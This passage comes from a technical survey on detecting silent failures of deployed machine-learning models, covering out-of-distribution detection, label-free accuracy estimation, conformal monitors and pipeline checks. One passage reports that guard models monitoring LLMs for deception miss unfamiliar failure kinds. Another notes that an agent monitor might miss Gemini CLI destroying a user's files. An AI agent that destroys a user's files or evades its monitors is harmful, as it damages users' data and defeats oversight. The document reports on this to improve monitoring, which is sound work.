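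If the set includes all possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, the task is not learnable. The obstacle is overlap, which occurs when both distributions can produce the same input. Many representation mismatches cause overlap. The date 04/05 looks the same whether it means April 5 or May 4, as does a weight of 73 whether it is in pounds or kilograms.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a detector can't always learn to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues prove that, without overlap, detectors built from fully connected neural networks can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible images is enormous, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a practical amount of data will be enough. The paper also identifies cases where detection can be learned, including when the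 unfamiliar images clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. It concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that these results are too pessimistic. They relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of data an algorithm needs may depend on the situation. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data does not guarantee learnability, but a gap that always exceeds a known distance τ does. A detector can then safely accept every input within τ of a training example, and as examples accumulate, the accepted area grows to cover nearly all familiar inputs. If the familiar data also fit within a region of known size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

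This helps explain why detectors often do well on benchmarks whose unfamiliar images look very different from the familiar ones. It is less reassuring for an operator, who cannot confirm that the gap exists without knowing what unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

### Do the scores measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic criticism that distance and confidence scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual for the model, and a confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which known class to choose. The paper argues that no minor adjustment can fix this.

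In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks and was then shown dogs. Its training didn't require it to learn what separates dogs from cats, so it gave them nearly the same features. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Confidence scores can be low on familiar images that are ambiguous, such as the many ImageNet photographs that contain several labeled objects. The scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

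Li and colleagues also trained an "oracle" on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. It could not fully separate the two on difficult datasets, so some error is unavoidable for any detector that uses those features. This unavoidable error was still over 5% for the largest network they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best selection for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others.

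A related objection, more important for silent failures, is that a model can get unfamiliar inputs right. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods optimized for detecting unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at detecting errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise found that simple scores based on probabilities were best at detecting misclassified images, while the best scores for detecting unfamiliar images depended on the network and the size of the shift.

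Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier partly defend the detectors. They argue that detectors often fail because they don't suit the network's internal features, and that developers can predict which detectors will suit a given network. Their method takes eight measurements of a trained network's geometry and recommends a shortlist of detectors, without using any unfamiliar data. They developed it on one network design and tested it on another. The performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available one was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector. The method can help developers choose a detector, but it doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because even the best available detector may miss many unfamiliar inputs.

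Some disappointing results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark had included a class from the training data among its supposedly unfamiliar images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementary to the criticism by Li and colleagues, not as a rebuttal. Faulty tests can also make a detector look better than it is. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found that part of a reported improvement disappeared when the unfamiliar images came from a different dataset.

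Other recent results suggest that a detector needs to be tested on the specific model it will monitor. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same design but different training. A network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well detectors worked on it, and many detectors did worse when the training differed from the standard recipe. Retraining a classifier may therefore weaken its monitor, even if the classifier improves.

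The results were worse still in materials science. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on models that predict material properties. Every detector that had no labeled examples of unfamiliar data had a median AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, the score for random guessing. Choosing the best distance score for each setting in hindsight raised the average AUROC only to 0.553.

Results for language models are more encouraging. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested *guard models*, which check another model's conversations for unsafe behavior, on seven kinds of failure, including deception. Guard models often missed kinds of failure that were absent from their training. A small guard model combined with a detector of unfamiliar text did better than a guard model 20 times larger used alone. The detector was useful here as a supplement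 to a monitor that looks for harm. The test conversations were not new relative to the models' pretraining, so novel failures may be harder to catch.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies distance scores to agents. Its monitor learns from successful runs and scores each new run by its most unusual step. This could catch an agent that behaves strangely after a failed command, but it might have missed Gemini CLI, which destroyed Gupta's files through a series of ordinary "move" commands.

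### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking harm

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar data would flag harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on the same objects from the opposite range. The two-sample test correctly detected a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. The test also detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had assumed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

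Developers often want a model to cope with such changes. Li and colleagues point out that networks are designed to give the same answer when an image changes in ways that don't matter, such as an object moving to one side. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images conflicts with that goal. In their experiment, this training improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

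An alarm can also trigger an automatic response that isn't needed. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a convoy of vehicles that read road signs. If an image of a sign seems unfamiliar, the vehicle switches to a more limited form of cruise control. The switch is sensible if the vehicle has misread the sign, but unnecessary if the sign is just dirty and the vehicle has read it correctly.

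False alarms can easily outnumber true ones when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Li and colleagues found that, across 14 networks, a confidence threshold loose enough to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of 10,000 images were unfamiliar, a detector with those rates would flag fewer than 40 of them along with 495 familiar images, so fewer than one alarm in 13 would be correct.

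To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the live images that a domain classifier rates as most unlike the training data. If the deployed model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labeling the whole sample, but it still requires someone who knows the right answers. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues try to do without labels in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) by measuring how much several predictive models disagree. Their monitor, D3M, is designed not to raise an alarm when a shift does no harm, and they tested it on standard benchmarks and a large hospital dataset.

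The opposite error, missing harm on inputs that look familiar, is more dangerous because the monitor raises no alarm. Bungert and colleagues found malignant skin lesions from a new clinic that were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data. The classifier's internal features placed some of them deep among the benign lesions, and it confidently classified them as benign. A distance score based on those features would probably have rated these lesions as typical. In some other cases, brightening the image was enough to make the classifier call a malignant lesion benign.

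In the earlier hospital example, no score computed from the input could distinguish a patient whose admission records are missing from one who has never been admitted, because the model receives 0 for both.

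## Can falling accuracy be detected when the right answers are unknown?

Recording every input and output of a model for months may not reveal how often the model is right, because the same data can fit different sets of right answers.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a shop uses a model to approve or refuse refunds, and 1,000 requests arrive in a month. In the first scenario, the refund period is 60 days and the model decides 950 requests correctly, so it is 95% accurate. Its correct decisions include approving 350 requests made between day 31 and day 60. The 50 mistakes all involve requests made before day 31 or after day 60.

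In the second world, the shop has cut the period to 30 days and forgotten to update the model. The same 1,000 requests arrive, and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence. Now the 350 approvals are wrong too, and accuracy is 60%.

A monitor that receives only inputs and outputs must produce the same result in both worlds, because it has the same data in both. Adding randomness doesn't help. If the monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first world, it has a 5% chance of detecting the failure in the second, however many requests it receives.

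Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that developers who know the training distribution, p0(x, y), and the distribution of new inputs, p\*(x), exactly can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new inputs only if their assumptions leave a single possible p\*(y|x), the probability of each label given a new input. Anyone who knew p\*(y|x) could also build the best possible classifier, so in general, estimating accuracy is as hard as solving the task.

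Label-free measures cannot detect pure concept shift, in which the right answers for given inputs change but the distribution of inputs does not. When *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this kind of shift in two domains, every label-free measure changed by exactly zero. Criminals can cause such a shift deliberately, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attacks that change fraud patterns without changing the distribution of inputs.

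Every label-free method therefore needs an assumption about the shift, and the unlabeled data may not show which assumption is right. Suppose a blood test comes back high for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. Half the training patients are sick, and a model calls a patient sick whenever the result is high, which makes it 80% accurate. At a new clinic, 36% of results are high, down from 60% in training, and two different shifts could explain the drop. If sick patients are simply rarer there, they make up 10% of the total and the model's accuracy falls to 72%. If instead each result means the same risk of sickness as before (covariate shift), accuracy rises to 83%.

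### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, developers can reuse old labeled examples by giving more weight to those that are common in deployment. For a model f and n labeled examples from p0, the estimated error rate is

(1/n) Σ w(x_i)·1[f(x_i) ≠ y_i], where w(x) = p\*(x)/p0(x)

The term 1[f(x_i) ≠ y_i] is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The method assumes covariate shift and that every kind of live input occurs in the training distribution, because no weight can make up for a kind of patient with no labeled examples.

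Even when both assumptions hold, the estimate can be too noisy to use. Suppose patients over 80 make up 1% of the training distribution and 50% of the deployment distribution. Each of them then gets a weight of 50. A set of 1,000 labeled examples includes about ten such patients, and one more mistake among them raises the estimated error rate by five percentage points.

The noise grows very quickly as the distributions move apart. If an input follows a bell curve and its average moves by d standard deviations, the average squared weight is exp(d²). By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 labeled examples are worth 10,000/exp(d²) examples from the new distribution. That is about 3,700 for d = 1, 180 for d = 2 and barely more than one for d = 3. Small changes also add up across inputs, so moving each of 36 independent inputs by half a standard deviation adds as much noise as moving one of them by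 three.

A representation mismatch violates the first assumption, but often looks the same as an ordinary covariate shift. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) used data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which subscribers will leave. They simulated a real decline in listening and, separately, a failed database join that set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

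| Simulated change | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting gave an almost exact estimate for the real decline, but after the failed join its estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Many users with a recorded activity of zero were still listening, so they were less likely to leave than the truly inactive users whose examples the method gave more weight. Optimal transport instead assumes that each live record is an altered version of an old one and has the same right answer, and it failed for the real decline.

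Leest and colleagues conclude that engineers need to record what happens inside the data pipeline, such as whether each join found a match. Engineers can then reproduce a pipeline fault on labeled data and measure its effect on accuracy. In experiments with simulated faults, separating pipeline faults from changes in the population generally improved the accuracy estimates. The method still assumes that the records cover the fault that occurred.

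### Confidence thresholds and pairs of models

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, which is right only if the model is still calibrated on p\*. Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which instead assumes that the share of cases below a confidence threshold continues to match the error rate. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 labeled examples wrong. Developers set the threshold so that exactly 100 of the 1,000 examples fall below it, say at 0.7. If 25% of live cases later fall below 0.7, they estimate the accuracy at 75%. The cases below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong.

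Developers can also train two models on the same data from different random starting points, and estimate the error rate as the share of live cases where they disagree. This assumes that the models disagree as often as a single model is wrong. If both have learned the same shortcut, they will agree on wrong answers.

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many datasets. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy for two of the methods, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on familiar data. The last column is for photographs of new subtypes of familiar object classes.

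| Method | What must stay true | Newly collected ImageNet photographs | New subtypes of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting by confidence | Accuracy at each confidence level is the same as before | 6.5 | 31.5 |
| Average confidence | The model is calibrated | 6.0 | 29.9 |
| Two-model disagreement | Disagreement equals the error rate | 6.2 | 29.6 |
| ATC (entropy version) | The share below the threshold equals the error rate | 0.8 | 18.3 |

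ATC was the most accurate method in both columns, and on recollected photographs it was good enough for most practical purposes. With new subtypes, the true accuracy could easily be 62% when the estimate is 80%. An operator who doesn't know which kind of shift has occurred can't tell which of these error figures applies.

Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a model misses them all, it is still 99% accurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that adjusts confidence separately for each class, so it can estimate sensitivity (the share of sick patients a model finds) as well as accuracy. Across six tasks, MOVAL reduced estimation error relative to earlier methods by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for outlining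 structures in images. It was designed mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, and it assumes that the adjustments developers fit on familiar data still work after the change. That assumption would fail for the small, round malignant lesions that Bungert's classifier labeled benign with high confidence.

### D3M: looking for a model that disagrees

An operator may not need an accuracy estimate. D3M, the monitor by Nguyen and colleagues from the previous section, only checks for signs that the model has become worse. It is based on the idea of underspecification. If some models that fit the training data about as well as the deployed one now disagree strongly with it, the training data are no longer enough to determine which is right.

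Training many complete models would take a lot of computation, so D3M varies only the last layer. For each input, this layer produces a bell curve for every class score instead of a single number. The deployed model's answer ȳ is the class whose probability, averaged over these curves, is highest. The monitor then works in two stages.

Before deployment, D3M draws a batch of m familiar inputs that were not used for training. It samples scores from the bell curves, turns them into probabilities and draws a label for each input. It does this K = 5,000 times and measures how often each set of labels ŷ differs from the deployed model's answers:

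φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ 1[ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i]

Repeating this for 1,000 batches gives a record of how large the maximum disagreement φ normally is. In use, D3M computes φ for a batch of live inputs and raises an alarm if it is among the highest α of the recorded values. Suppose batches contain 50 cases, α is 10%, and 900 of the 1,000 recorded values are below 0.30. The alarm then sounds if any of the 5,000 sampled sets of labels differs from the model's answers on at least 15 of the 50 live cases. This stage needs neither right answers nor the training data, which is useful for a hospital that is not allowed to keep other patients' records on the device.

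Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealized two-class version that can search all models with a low error rate on the training distribution. If none of these models disagrees with the deployed one more often on live data than on familiar data, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + (1 − α)·O(exp(−nε₀² + d))

Here n is the number of training examples, ε₀ is a safety margin, d measures how flexible the models are, and O means "up to a constant factor". The second term becomes negligible once nε₀² is well above d. This is realistic for simple models, but d can be enormous for a large neural network, which may make the bound uninformative.

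D3M's guarantee of detecting a true shift holds only if the maximum disagreement is higher on live data than on familiar data. If the batch is also large enough, D3M detects the shift with a probability of at least (1 − β)·(1 − O(exp(−nε₀² + d))), where designers choose β. The necessary batch size grows with 1/(ξ − 2ε_f)², where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement for any one model and ε_f is the deployed model's error rate on familiar data. For ξ = 0.3, raising ε_f from 0.05 to 0.10 makes the necessary batch about four times as large. If the maximum disagreement is no higher on live data, the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, however many cases arrive.

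These guarantees concern disagreement, not accuracy. If accuracy falls while the right answers for given inputs stay the same, disagreement with at least one model, the correct one, must rise. But disagreement can also rise while the deployed model is still right. According to the paper, a rise in disagreement would prove a fall in accuracy if it were at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on how much the shift changes the probability of any event and ε is the error on familiar data. However, a rise in disagreement is itself a change in the probability of an event, so it can't exceed κ, and no actual shift can meet the condition. The evidence that D3M can ignore harmless shifts is therefore experimental.

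The most relevant experiment used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on older records to predict whether each patient would die within 14 days, using 900 features that included test results from the first 48 hours. They then ran the model on records from each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. The other methods tested raised more false alarms.

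The second test used a model trained only on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died. It was tested on batches of 200 that included a growing share of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. The model's performance fell clearly, and D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives. Every method detected the change in age, so this test alone does not favor D3M, but D3M did well on both tests. A batch of 200 younger patients includes fewer than two deaths on average, so even the true outcomes, known two weeks later, would not have been enough to estimate accuracy well from one batch.

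On three public datasets where models are known to do worse, the share of shifts detected depended strongly on batch size. The table compares D3M with Detectron and with a test for any change in the classifier's outputs. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and extra training during use.

| Shift | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 200 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | Output test, 50 cases |
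|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 99% | 82% | 46% |
| Recollected CIFAR-10 photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 87% |

D3M's figures are probably optimistic. The experimenters chose its settings partly by how well it detected these same shifts. An operator couldn't do that, because the detection rate can't be measured for a shift that hasn't happened yet. The experimenters also counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, which an operator can check before deployment, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. Even with this selection, the results for 50 heart patients varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

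### Alarms that stay valid under continuous checking

*Conformal martingales* extend the approach of Luo's monitor, described in the previous section, to almost any measure of how strange a case is.

Suppose strangeness is the distance between a prediction and the right answer. For each new case, the monitor computes a p-value, roughly the share of cases so far that are at least as strange. If the order of the cases carries no information (*exchangeability*), every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The monitor tests this by multiplying its score by 1 + e(p − 0.5), where e is −1, 0 or 1. With e = −1, a strange case with p = 0.02 multiplies the score by 1.48, and an ordinary one with p = 0.98 multiplies it by 0.52. As with Luo's monitor, the alarm threshold limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

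A plain conformal martingale also raises alarms for harmless shifts. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore re-weights earlier cases to match the new inputs, as in importance weighting. Its monitor goes off when the right answers have changed or when the inputs have moved too far for the weights to correct. A second martingale, which uses only inputs, helps to distinguish these causes. If only the main alarm goes off, the likely cause is a change in the right answers, known as a concept shift.

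WATCH detected a simulated concept shift in medical spending data after about 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for a method that tracks errors directly and has the same limit on false alarms. But WATCH needs the right answer after each prediction. In the refund example, it would detect the new policy quickly if someone checked every decision, but without those checks it would not have the right answers it needs.

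*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method that tracks errors directly. It computes a lower bound on the average error rate since launch and raises an alarm when this exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. Operators can check the bounds as often as they like, and the method makes no assumption about the kind of shift. It does need the right answers, though they can arrive late.

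*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model, in place of the right answers, to flag cases where the first is likely to be badly wrong. Suppose labeled tests show that false flags make up 2% of all cases. If the second model later flags 20% of live cases, at least 18% of live cases should be bad errors, before allowing for chance. This assumes that false flags do not become more common in use. On US census data, with shifts between states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been tiny, but an operator could still rely on an alarm much more than on the absence of one.

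Limits on false alarms can also fail when their assumptions are wrong. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, ran a conformal martingale on real weather, traffic and electricity data with no added errors. The monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs, when it would have done so in at most about 7 if the data had been exchangeable, as the limit assumes.

Some of those alarms could reflect real changes in weather or traffic. But the monitor also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift when its scores came from the complete forecasting system. On independent artificial scores, the same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. The system's forecasts overlapped heavily in time and it kept adjusting itself, so successive scores were not exchangeable.

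The alarms triggered an automatic correction, which did more damage than the changes it was meant to handle. On the weather data, it raised one forecasting model's cumulative error from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. Han and Qu recommend testing a monitor within the complete system on data without a shift, and reporting how many alarms it raises. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents a software package for these tests. By design, the package's martingale code does not include a response to alarms, so engineers have to decide separately how to respond.

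### What a few checked answers buy

The shop can't tell the two refund worlds apart with any amount of unlabeled data, but it usually can by checking 20 decisions. Suppose it picks 20 at random, has an employee check them against the current policy, and investigates if at least four are wrong. The chance of a false alarm is 1.6% if accuracy is 95%, and the chance of missing the failure is also 1.6% if accuracy is 60%.

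Smaller declines require far more checks to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the shop would need to check about 800 decisions.

For rare errors, a simple rule gives the number of reviews. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

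(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 reviews without an error, the bound is about 1%. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free reviews, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 reviews in total.

The rule requires no assumption about the model or the shift, but it does depend on reviewers catching the errors. If they miss half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound is also an average over all cases. If 1% of patients are over 80, 3,000 reviews include only about 30 of them, and the bound for that group is roughly 10%. The bound also covers only the period when the cases were collected. A team that checks ten cases a day needs 300 days to reach 3,000, and a fault that began a week ago could affect only about 70 of them.

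*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) argues that choosing cases deliberately can make better use of a small budget. But the 3/n rule doesn't apply to such a sample. If reviewers check only low-confidence cases, they learn nothing about confident errors, which are the most likely to be silent. A team could use part of its budget to check suspicious cases and find errors, and the rest to check random cases and estimate how many errors there are.

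A second model can also reduce the number of cases people need to review. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model's provisional answers to estimate the error rate across all live cases, then corrects that estimate using a few true answers. Suppose the provisional answers imply an error rate of 4% over 10,000 cases. People check 200 randomly chosen cases and find an error rate of 8%, while the provisional answers for those same cases imply 3%. The corrected estimate is 4 + (8 − 3) = 9%.

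This estimate is right on average, however bad the second model is, because the checked cases measure that model's bias. The better the second model, the less noisy the estimate and the earlier an alarm can go off. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms that holds for any kind of shift. But the true answers must come from a random sample of current cases, and getting them is often the hardest part.

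### Answers that arrive late or not at all

In many applications, the right answers are available only after a delay. Leest and colleagues give the examples of fraud, which may be discovered only through an investigation or a customer's complaint, and loan defaults, which occur months after the lending decision. However good its statistical tests are, a lender that approves 1,000 loans a month and needs a year to learn whether each one is sound will approve 12,000 with a faulty model before it has complete results for the first month.

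Incomplete results can also be misleading. Suppose a fraud model misses 100 fraudulent payments among 10,000, and customers report 40 of them within a month. If the bank treats the remaining payments as honest, it will calculate a miss rate of 0.4% instead of 1%. Recent months will tend to look better than older ones because customers have had less time to report fraud, and this can hide a real decline. The bank could compare months by counting only fraud reported within the same period after payment, but this works only if customers still report fraud as quickly as before.

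Sometimes the right answer stays unknown because the system's own decision prevents anyone from observing it. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected ones would have. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. The model was right about 870 people if 100 of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, but about only 670 if 300 would have. The lender's records are the same in both cases, so this is another pair of situations that no test of those records can tell apart, even after every loan has ended. Approving a small random share of the applicants the model rejects would distinguish them, but some of those loans would probably go unpaid.

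Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome used to check it. Suppose the hospital's readmission model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 50% risk of returning, and a nurse's follow-up care halves that risk. Only about 25 return, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. If the hospital retrains it on these outcomes, the model may rate similar patients as low-risk and stop sending the alerts that protected them.

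Withholding treatment from a random group of patients would reveal the true risk, but it would be hard to defend if the treatment is known to work. The hospital could instead ask clinicians to review a random sample of records without seeing the model's score. That would catch wrong inputs, such as a missing admission history, though a clinician's estimate of a patient's risk is also only a prediction.

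## What checks and logs bring silent failures to light?

A hospital may not have time for clinicians to review records. Many faults take less work to find, because engineers can often check one step of a system without knowing whether the final prediction was right. For example, they can check whether a patient has had four earlier admissions without waiting to see what happens to her later.

### Schema validation

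A *schema* is a list of rules for the data a model receives, such as which fields must be present and the type and range of values each may hold. Software tests every record against the rules and reports violations. It would catch a missing blood-pressure field, a weight of 730 kilograms, or a department code that was not in the training data. Google recommends using the same schema for training and live data, and separately checking statistics the schema doesn't cover, such as the share of missing values.

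Such checks take little work to write, but many developers don't write them. In *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2024) collected 297,800 public notebooks, which combine code with its output. Only 8.5% contained an assertion, a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false. About 60% printed results, which help only if someone reads them. Notebooks are mainly for experiments, so production code may contain more assertions, but developers often turn notebooks into production scripts.

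A schema misses values that are wrong but permitted, such as the admission count of 0 that the hospital's record system returns for an unmatched patient. Rules that combine several fields catch some of these. For example, a rule on age and weight could flag a ten-year-old recorded at 73 kilograms. The hospital's best rule would reject a 0 that came without a successful match, but the hospital would first have to change the record system to send a match status with every admission count.

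Somebody also has to keep reading the alerts. Shankar and colleagues report that engineers at Meta were alerted whenever the share of non-missing values in a feature fell by more than 30%. So many of these alerts were false that the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method.

### Recomputing live inputs

The most direct test for a representation mismatch is to run the same events through the training and live pipelines. Almeida describes how Nubank does this. The live service logs an identifier for each prediction and the feature values the model received. Another program regenerates the training features for the same dates, joins the two sets by identifier and compares them record by record. The join also keeps records that appear in only one set. An unmatched record may mean that the live model is scoring cases it was never meant for, such as second loans when it was trained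 only on first loans.

In the hospital example, 15 of each day's 1,000 patients have prior admissions that the live system records as 0, so 1.5% of records differ between the pipelines. The probability of finding at least one mismatch in n randomly chosen records is

1 − (1 − 0.015)ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one mismatch is 53% with 50 records, 78% with 100, 95% with 200 and about 99% with 300. The day's totals move by only about one standard error, which is weak evidence, because patients vary so much in how often they have been admitted. The comparison subtracts each patient's count in one pipeline from the same patient's count in the other, so this variation cancels out and a single mismatch is worth investigating.

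Averaging the differences would hide most of this advantage. If the affected patients have two earlier admissions each, the average difference over 1,000 patients is only 0.03. Almeida therefore recommends plotting the share of exact matches and the percentiles of the differences as well as the average.

The method depends on the training pipeline finding the correct count. If it uses the same faulty lookup, both pipelines return 0 and the comparison shows no difference. The hospital would then need a second way to match patients, perhaps an overnight job that uses insurance numbers. Teams that train on logged live features have no second calculation to compare with unless they keep running one on a sample. Zinkevich advises teams that can't log live features for every example to log them for at least a small fraction, so that they can check that the training and live features match.

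The second calculation must also use only information that was available when the model made its prediction. *USDB* (2026), which describes ByteDance's storage system for recommendation models, notes that signals about long videos can arrive minutes or hours late. If the second calculation, run the next day, includes these late signals, it will produce mismatches that are not faults. Filtering by timestamp doesn't solve this, because a late record can carry an early timestamp, so ByteDance's designers added version information that identifies which records the live model had received.

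Replayed values can also match live ones when both are out of date. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out that shared code and correct timing do not measure how old a live value is. If the live system used a six-hour-old count, a replay of the data available at that moment gives the same count. The log should therefore include the age of each value.

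Engineers can find some timing errors before launch. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system for detecting money laundering that was tested on simulated payments. One test replaced every event after a chosen moment and checked that no feature calculated for an earlier moment changed. Another compared the results of the batch and live code. These tests found three faults that code review had missed. In one, the database counted an empty row, so every account's first payment appeared to follow an earlier one. In another, the live code confused payments an account had sent with payments it had received.

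Almeida advises ignoring differences in the last few decimal places, which usually come from different programming languages. This is reasonable for features but risky for final scores. When Abolfadl converted a model to another file format, its scores changed by an average of 0.000000074. Yet 774 of 303,129 decisions changed, which raised the number of alerts by 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232. The alert threshold was only 0.000398, and rounding pushed some scores across it. Teams should therefore compare decisions as well as scores.

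A repair can also remove the evidence of a fault. Almeida describes a common mismatch in which one pipeline represents an empty list as a missing value and the other as 0. A common fix is to replace the missing values with zeros, which works if "missing" always means "none". In the hospital, this fix would make the two pipelines agree, but it would also erase the only sign that a match had failed.

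Before launch, a team can run a new model in *shadow mode*, where it receives live requests but nobody acts on its output. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting unusual ship movements, reports a drill with a bug planted in the live encoding of the features. The model passed the usual test on held-out data with a perfect AUROC of 1. The shadow comparison then showed an average score difference of 0.61, far above the limit of 0.05. The designers used a toy model and built the held-out data so that it would pass, so the drill is not evidence of how well real models perform, but it shows that a held-out test cannot detect a fault in the live code.

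### Reference inputs

Reference inputs are fixed test cases with known answers that engineers regularly send through the live system. They test parts of the system that comparing features misses, such as request routing and alert delivery. The hospital could create a fictional patient with four prior admissions and check every hour that the model scores her at 0.55 and that the alert arrives.

If matching fails only for certain patients, such as those with hyphenated surnames, a single fictional patient might always match her record, so the hospital needs a varied set. It can give every test patient prior admissions, and about 5% of them should then fail to match if they resemble real patients. A set of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The system has to label the test patients so that no nurse tries to call them, but it must process them with the same software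 as real patients.

Language models complicate the comparison because their answers vary. For changes to ranking systems, Zinkevich recommends first comparing the system with itself to measure how much its results vary without any change, then sending the same sample of queries through the complete old and new systems. This advice also applies to language models. Detecting rare faults also takes many requests. If a fault misroutes 0.8% of requests, 300 reference requests have a 91% chance of including at least one misrouted request, and a misrouted request may still get a correct answer.

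Sending the same request to a system in two ways and comparing the results can reveal a fault even if nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a service that decided who could access a company's resources. Its decision on the same request differed depending on whether the request came through a web page or directly from other software. Each channel performed acceptably on its own, so the team found the inconsistency only when it sent the same requests through both.

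A test can also reach the wrong model. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), the sequel to the June study of one personal assistant, reports a weekly health check that passed for three months while testing the last backup model instead of the main one. A reference test should therefore record which model answered.

### Post-condition checks

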